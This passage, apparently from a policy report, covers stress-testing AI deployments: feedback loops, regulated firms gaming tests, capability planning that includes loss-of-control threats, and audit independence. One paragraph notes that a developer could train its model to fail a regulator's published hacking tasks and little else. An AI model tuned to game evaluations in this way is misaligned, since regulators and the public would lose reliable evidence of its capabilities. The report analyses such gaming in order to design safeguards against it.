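| From the path to developers' funding | How much investors would give or withhold | Share prices moved after some events, but other news broke at the same time |
| From funding and chips to capability | How much a given cut slows progress | One anonymous estimate for Moonshot, and disagreement about how much computing power matters |
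| From the path to release terms | How likely a developer or government is to restrict a model | A few cases, too few to give a rate |
| From release terms to misuse | How much harm changes with access | Expert estimates for a few types of cybercrime, with very wide ranges |
| From release terms to market power | Which suppliers gain customers, and what switching costs | Market shares that depend on the method, and one British poll on switching |
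| From the path to customers' precautions | How many arrange a backup after a warning | Apparently none |

The last gap would be the cheapest to fill. A health ministry could send an outage scenario to 100 hospital groups chosen at random from 200, then count the groups with backup contracts six months later. If 35 of the warned groups and 20 of the others had one, the warning would have raised the share with a contract by about 15 percentage points. The other 100 would get the scenario six months late, which could leave them less prepared if an outage happened in the meantime.

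Sudden outside events can help researchers test other links. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* notes that measuring how AI predictions feed into markets would require an outside disruption to those predictions, and cites a study that used Italy's ban on ChatGPT this way. Researchers could make similar use of the American order in June that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, by comparing how fast European and American firms signed up with other suppliers afterwards.

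Even a crude feedback loop can change the result of a joint test. In the paid access scenario, harm is $108 million against a limit of $150 million, and the concentration index is 3,000 against a limit of 4,000. If officials respond to the published harm by tightening identity checks, each published $1 million prevents $0.5 million of harm, as before, but also adds 10 points to the index because the cost of the checks drives out small suppliers.

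| | Published harm | Harm after the response | Concentration index after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $108 million | $54 million | **4,080** |
| Self-consistent estimate | $72 million | $72 million | 3,720 |
| Self-consistent estimate, attackers double | $144 million | $144 million | **4,440** |

Bold figures exceed the limit. If the ministry stops after the first round, it wrongly concludes that paid access fails on concentration. The result under the shock matters more. When the number of attackers doubled in the original test, paid access failed on misuse, with $216 million in harm. Once officials respond, harm stays just under the limit, but the market becomes too concentrated. An analyst who left out the response would have warned the ministry about misuse instead of concentration.

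### Keeping responses out, or showing them separately

Nobody can yet run the full feedback loop for AI, so test designers need simpler methods. The Government Office for Science leaves policy out of its scenarios so that officials can add the policy they want to test and compare the results with and without it. Analysts then do not have to guess what a future government would do, and ministers cannot dismiss a scenario for assuming a decision the government would never take.

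A policy-free path to 2030 becomes less believable with each year it covers, because governments rarely let serious harm grow without responding. It is also hard to decide what counts as policy. In the office's Take-Off scenario, an American public-private partnership decides who gets the best systems, which is a policy, though not a British one. Readers who mistake the baseline for a forecast may overestimate the danger, or underestimate it if governments would in fact respond by racing each other.

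Reporting the result with and without responses costs more work but hides less. For a single figure, the calculation is short. If each published $1 changes harm by *b* dollars, then

self-consistent harm = harm without a response / (1 − *b*)

| Change in harm for each published $1 | Paid access | Paid access, attackers double |
|---|---|---|
| −$0.50 | $72 million | $144 million |
| −$0.25 | $86 million | **$173 million** |
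| No response | $108 million | **$216 million** |
| +$0.25 | $144 million | **$288 million** |
| +$0.50 | **$216 million** | **$432 million** |

The analyst can also calculate how strong the response would have to be to change the test's outcome. Paid access stays within the $150 million limit unless each published $1 adds more than 28 cents of harm. If the number of attackers doubles, it exceeds the limit unless each published $1 prevents at least 44 cents of harm. Officials can debate whether those responses are plausible without agreeing on an exact number. But they could pick the row that suits them, so the ministry should decide which rows count before it sees the results.

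Using many paths spreads the risk of choosing the wrong response and keeps any one path from getting all the attention, but somebody has to write, update and read them. The rows in the table are not equally likely, so they don't imply that paid access has a one-in-five chance of failing.

A simpler way is to leave feedback out and make the other assumptions harsher. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025), a member of the Federal Reserve's board, explains that the Fed's bank stress test does not model how trouble at several large banks would spread between them, so he considers conservative assumptions elsewhere appropriate. This works only if the missing feedback makes things worse. When people's responses reduce harm, the harsher assumptions make the test too strict. They also do not show that the danger may move from misuse to market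 power.

### How much to publish, and when

A government can also limit feedback by publishing less, or later. Where warnings lead to precautions, this increases harm. In the example, publishing the self-consistent figure reduces yearly harm from $108 million to $72 million, so a six-month delay would add about $18 million in harm. If publishing the figure would start a race instead, the same delay would prevent harm. An analyst can't tell whether secrecy helps without knowing which way people will respond.

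Organisations under test also have a reason to respond in ways that get them a better result. The Federal Reserve has spent two years arguing about this. According to Bao (2026), a Chinese news report, it announced in December 2024 that it would make its bank stress test more transparent, and later that month groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued for more transparency. In October 2025 the board proposed to publish its models every year and take comments on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. The documents would include each model's equations, variables and coefficients, according to a Federal Reserve memo (2025).

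The case for openness about stress test models is reasonable. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that it could let banks see how much capital each line of business would require, plan further ahead and so lend more. Outsiders could also find mistakes in the models.

Barr voted against the proposal because banks could also find the models' blind spots. Suppose a model predicts losses of 4% on one kind of loan, but a bank's own analysts expect 7%. For a second kind, both estimates are 6%. If the bank moves $10 billion from the second kind to the first, its measured losses fall by $200 million, while the losses its analysts expect rise by $100 million. Barr also expected temporary hedges and other "window dressing". If many banks favoured the same assets, the test would create a new weakness that they shared.

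The bank improves its test result without becoming safer, whereas a hospital that reads a scenario and arranges a backup does become safer. Perdomo and colleagues simulate the same behaviour among loan applicants, who change details such as their number of credit lines to look safer but default just as often.

Asking for comment on scenarios can also give banks time to prepare for them. Under the older routine, the test used banks' accounts at 31 December, and the board had until 15 February to announce the scenarios. For 2026, the board published draft scenarios in October 2025 but still used the 31 December accounts (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As*, 2025), so banks had about two months to rearrange their books. Cook, also a board member, warned in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that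 the comment process could give banks "a window to change their answers". Cook thought the danger was smaller that year because the 2026 results did not affect capital requirements.

GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes a supervisor who defends the change by arguing that examiners can watch for shifts in banks' portfolios and act on them. Such monitoring probably catches crude tricks, such as a large hedge that appears in December and vanishes in January. It is less likely to catch a slow drift towards loans whose risk the models underestimate, because a bank can have ordinary business reasons for it.

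The board adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bao reports that Barr cast the only vote against. Even in banking, with its decades of data, nobody has shown how much banks will tailor their books to the test. Barr complained that the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate its effect on capital. The 2026 test can't show how strongly banks will respond, because they gained little capital relief from a better result.

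AI developers would have similar opportunities. If a regulator published the exact hacking tasks in its release test, a developer could train its model to fail those tasks and little else. A company that knew the date of a supplier-dependence test could sign a backup contract for that month. Publishing a detailed misuse scenario also creates a risk that publishing a bank scenario doesn't, because criminals can read it.

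A regulator could reduce these problems by publishing in stages. Before the test, it would announce the limits and the general kind of shock. It would then record the facts it needs, such as the model version, the list of people with access and the supplier contracts, and only afterwards release the scenario. The board suggested a similar change, moving the date of banks' accounts back to 30 September, before the draft scenarios come out. Banks could still tailor their books to the models, which stay public from one year to the next. For AI, independent reviewers could check the detailed tasks in private, and the regulator could replace some of the tasks each year.

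Barr points out that published models cannot be un-published, which is a good reason to start with less openness and add more later. Secrecy lets errors last longer and forces outsiders to take the results on trust, but a regulator can end it at any time.

Using several scenarios also makes tailoring harder, since a portfolio that looks safe in one may look risky in another. Bao reports that under the new rules, the relevant large trading banks will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the board will count the one that causes the larger loss. Cook also wants exploratory scenarios that do not directly set capital requirements. Banks would have less to gain from gaming them, and supervisors could try stranger shocks. But a bank also has less reason to fix a weakness when the result has no consequences.

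## Turning results into decisions

After a stress test, a ministry still has to decide what to fund, what to restrict and what to leave alone. Governments often do this by ranking risks by likelihood and impact, but that method works poorly for the worst AI risks.

### Why ranking by likelihood fails

Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for its public risk register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The register also treats AI as a chronic pressure, not as a source of sudden crises.

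The time limit probably excludes more than the likelihood limit. The experts who forecast epidemics for 2028 thought certain AI capabilities would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. That increase alone is 1,200 times the UK's minimum likelihood. But an assessment finished in December 2026 would leave out a danger that officials expect in 2029, however likely they think it is. An air traffic control service that needs three years to certify a replacement supplier would then start too late.

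Ranking would be unreliable even without the cut-offs, because estimates vary so much. Suppose losing a major AI supplier would cost $1 billion and has a 5% chance of happening in a year, for an expected loss of $50 million. Suppose also that a large cyberattack would cost $10 billion and that experts put its chance anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, for an expected loss between $10 million and $1 billion. The cyberattack could rank far above the supplier failure or well below it, depending on which expert's estimate the ministry uses.

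Disagreement can also stop people from acting together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes experiments on climate cooperation in which players must jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know where the dangerous threshold lies, their contributions collapse, even though they would all prefer to cooperate.

Probabilities are still useful for working out how likely a crisis would have to be for a precaution to pay off. If a standby contract costs $100,000 a year and would save $5 million in an outage, it pays for itself on average when the yearly chance of an outage is above 2%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 20% can still agree to sign the contract, because both estimates are above 2%.

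### Planning for capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking what a government would need to be able to do across many different crises. They sort the crises into four classes and choose three yes-or-no questions for each class.

| Class of threat | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Is access or deployment concentrated? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
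| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological harm | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised? | Is access or deployment concentrated? |
| Cyber harm | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is access or deployment concentrated? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

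Three questions with two possible answers each give 2³ = 8 combinations, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, it prefers the most severe. This makes the team consider cases it might otherwise skip, such as an authorised laboratory that causes an outbreak by accident. The full design would have 32 scenarios, but the pilot's library has only 28 or 29.

In this method, a capability is an action paired with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off an AI service that people are using. The team listed 65 such pairs. For each scenario, raters first apply three yes-or-no tests (whether the capability applies, could be ready in time and is irreplaceable), then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. They judge a capability at the earliest moment when a government acting in good faith would know it was needed, agree to use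 it and be able to.

### Five decision rules

Governments with different priorities can use the same ratings. Each decision rule selects the scenarios in which a capability counts, and the capability's priority is the share of scenarios selected. The last column shows the rules applied to an invented case, cutting off a hijacked AI service in a national cyber crisis. The cut-off has no substitute and scores 3 for effectiveness. It scores 2 for side effects because hospitals also lose the service.

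| Rule | The capability counts if | Does the cut-off count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps (2 or 3) without severe side effects | Yes |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis (3) without severe side effects | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | It helps, and its only costs are money and effort | No |
| No-substitute | It helps, and nothing else can replace it | Yes |
| Worst-case | It helps, nothing can replace it, and the scenario threatens humanity's existence | No |

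In the pilot, mobilising institutions and joint action with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start on both before settling its attitude to risk. Two cheap early steps would be to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check that it has working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators.

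The rules agree partly by definition, since any case that counts under decisive-only or do-no-harm also counts under no-regret, and any case that counts under worst-case also counts under no-substitute. Decisive-only differed most from the other rules. Under it, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, about one scenario in 28, because coordination helps in most crises but seldom ends one. The score for cutting off a deployed system rose to 0.32, the highest of any response.

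### Where governments are least ready

The most useful finding for a joint test is the difference between classes of threat. In the pilot, the gap between the capabilities that scenarios called for and those a government could use without preparing was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Existing health and cyber agencies can take on part of the work, but few countries have a body whose job is to stop a company or a minister from using AI to seize power.

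The 57% probably makes governments look better prepared than they are, because the ratings assume a government acting in good faith. If a head of government is using AI agents against opponents, the ministry's power to cut off a model does not protect them. A test of this threat should also include ratings of courts, legislatures and auditors.

None of the rated capabilities was indispensable in one power scenario, "Winning the AGI Race". Mengesha and colleagues think either their list has a gap or crisis response is the wrong tool for that problem. Crisis response may also be the wrong tool for market power, since dependence on a supplier builds up over years without an emergency that starts on a particular day.

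These results are tentative. The team did the ratings itself and covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, each with at most two ratings, so one changed rating can move a capability's score by nearly four percentage points. To finish the table, each rater would have to make 1,820 judgements. The team has tried using language models as raters, but their ratings still need checking against those of human experts. Few of the scenarios could happen in the Government Office for Science's slowest future, though that matters less now that the slow paths look out of date.

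### Signposts and if-then commitments

The planning study leaves open when a government should build each capability. A government can decide this using signposts, which are agreed events that show which path the world is on. An if-then commitment also specifies what someone will do when such an event occurs. To be usable, it needs a measurement, a threshold, a named person, an action, a deadline and a budget.

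The threshold has to allow for the time that the action takes. Suppose a health ministry fears open models that can complete 400-hour software tasks, and needs six months to prepare its hospitals. Open models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so if the ministry waits until a closed model reaches 400 hours, it has only three months. It needs to act three months sooner. If task lengths double every seven months, the right trigger is

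400 × 2^(−3/7) ≈ 300 hours

If they double every three months, the trigger is 200 hours.

Measurement error matters as much as timing. The upper end of METR's range for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate, so a model measured at 130 hours might manage 300. A ministry that acts on the top of the range gets more warning but also more false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility while missed warnings let harm build up, and argues this is one reason organisations prefer vague plans.

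Leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted if-then commitments to add safeguards or hold back a release when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the thresholds differ between companies, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on what its rivals verifiably do.

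Governments have made fewer such commitments. Laws in the EU and California already require AI companies to report serious incidents, and a New York law will do the same from January 2027. These duties assume that the officials who receive a report can trace the cause and contain the damage.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what they would do in each, what would trigger that response and how much money they had set aside for it. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The filings would also give analysts some evidence on the links that scenario feedback depends on, such as how many customers would arrange a backup after a warning. Companies could still file plans they don't intend to follow, and a bond would deter this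 only if somebody could prove that the trigger had occurred.

### What should follow a failed test

The right response depends on why the test failed, and each response can make the other risk worse.

| Cause of the failure | Response | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would get a model before defenders had fixed their systems | Delay the release | The developer and its staff keep the best model to themselves for longer |
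| Defenders lack tools that attackers have | Give more defenders early access | Firms left off the list fall behind, and criminals have more accounts to steal |
| Customers can't wait out an outage or refuse a price rise | Arrange a second supplier | Attackers have a second system to break into |
| Many organisations would fail together | Designate the shared supplier as critical and oversee it | Compliance costs may weigh most on smaller rivals |

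Delaying a release helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Moody's gives a median of 87 days to fix an exploited flaw. At that pace, defenders would fix about a tenth of the flaws during a two-week delay and about three-quarters during a six-month delay. They can't fix flaws they haven't found, so a ministry that asks for a delay should usually also ask for defenders to get early access.

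Adding a second supplier is often the cheapest response, if it doesn't depend on the first. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes how the payments company Form3 runs on several cloud providers at once, so that payments continue if one fails. That protects Form3's customers from a cloud outage, but not from the failure of Form3.

### The UK's critical suppliers

Designating suppliers for regulatory oversight is the slowest response, as Britain's experience shows. In 2023 Parliament gave financial regulators the power to oversee "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

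By April 2026 the Treasury had designated no companies. CNA reported that Meg Hillier, who chairs parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". The EU had already named 19 technology companies under its own law on digital resilience in finance, according to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

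The UK's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The Treasury added five more companies in November and expects the total to stay small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

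Once designated, a supplier has a legal duty to use scenarios. The Bank of England (2024) sets out what regulators expect:

- The supplier sets the longest disruption that it considers tolerable for each critical service.
- At least once a year, it tests whether it would stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. These include the failure of its own key suppliers, and ransomware or a malicious insider.
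- It assumes that the disruption has happened, and doesn't weigh up how likely it was.
- It names any scenario in which it would exceed the limit.
- It plans for how customers would leave if the service ended, for instance after a change of ownership, an insolvency or sanctions.

These duties come close to the stress test that AI needs. The limit includes a time measure, and the exit plans cover a merger and an export cut, two of the three market shocks. But the first four suppliers have until July 2027 to run their first tests, about four years after Parliament created the power. Each supplier also sets its own limit, although it must tell its customers what it is.

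The regime covers resilience and nothing else. A supplier that doubled its prices and never had an outage would meet every requirement.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are harms to health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to model developers, not to other companies that build systems with their models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer must go through the Code's risk process before any major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model.

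The Code calls for developers to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, but largely lets them decide how many to write and in how much detail. It also calls for them to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce has discussed combining these estimates into an industry-wide forecast. A shared forecast would be harder for one company to bias, but it could speed up a race if a developer learned that its rivals expected a breakthrough within a year.

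*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists the Code's four priority risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Market power is not among them. A developer could add concentrated power to its own list of systemic risks, but it has little reason to investigate its own dominance. Merger reviews assess competition one deal at a time. As of December 2026, no law appears to require anyone to test what would happen if a dominant AI supplier raised its prices or refused to serve a customer.

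### How results mislead

Passing a stress test means only that the deployment stayed within its limits under the chosen shocks. Emmerson and colleagues built a public dashboard that turns safety tests of 18 models into scores out of 100. Scoring each model on its worst response to each test item, instead of the average, lowered the scores by 14 to 37 points. Of 21 volunteers who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not show. The sample is tiny, but a ministry should expect readers to be similarly unsure what a plain "pass" does not show.

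The British rules counter this by making suppliers name the scenarios they would fail, and the Bank of England warns them against a "good news culture" in their reports. A ministry could similarly publish the smallest shock that would reverse each pass. In the invented release example, paid access passes the misuse test but would fail it if the number of attackers rose by 40%.

Changing the limits after seeing the result is an easier way to mislead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard order, in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses any. In the release example, restricted release fails when the limit on the concentration index is 4,000 and passes when it is 5,500, so a minister who already favours it could get that result by changing one number. If a limit turns out to be badly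 chosen, the ministry can apply a new one to the next test and report this test under the old limit.

Tests can also mislead when the tester depends on the company under test. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. An auditor that the client chooses and pays has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract.

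Suppose that half of all models are unsafe, and that a lenient auditor passes 99% of the safe ones and 95% of the unsafe ones. A pass then raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to only 51%. If a stricter auditor passes the same share of safe models but only 20% of the unsafe ones, a pass raises that chance to 83%.

A regulator could choose the auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. That would remove the financial pressure, but the auditors would still need the developer to show them its models and logs.
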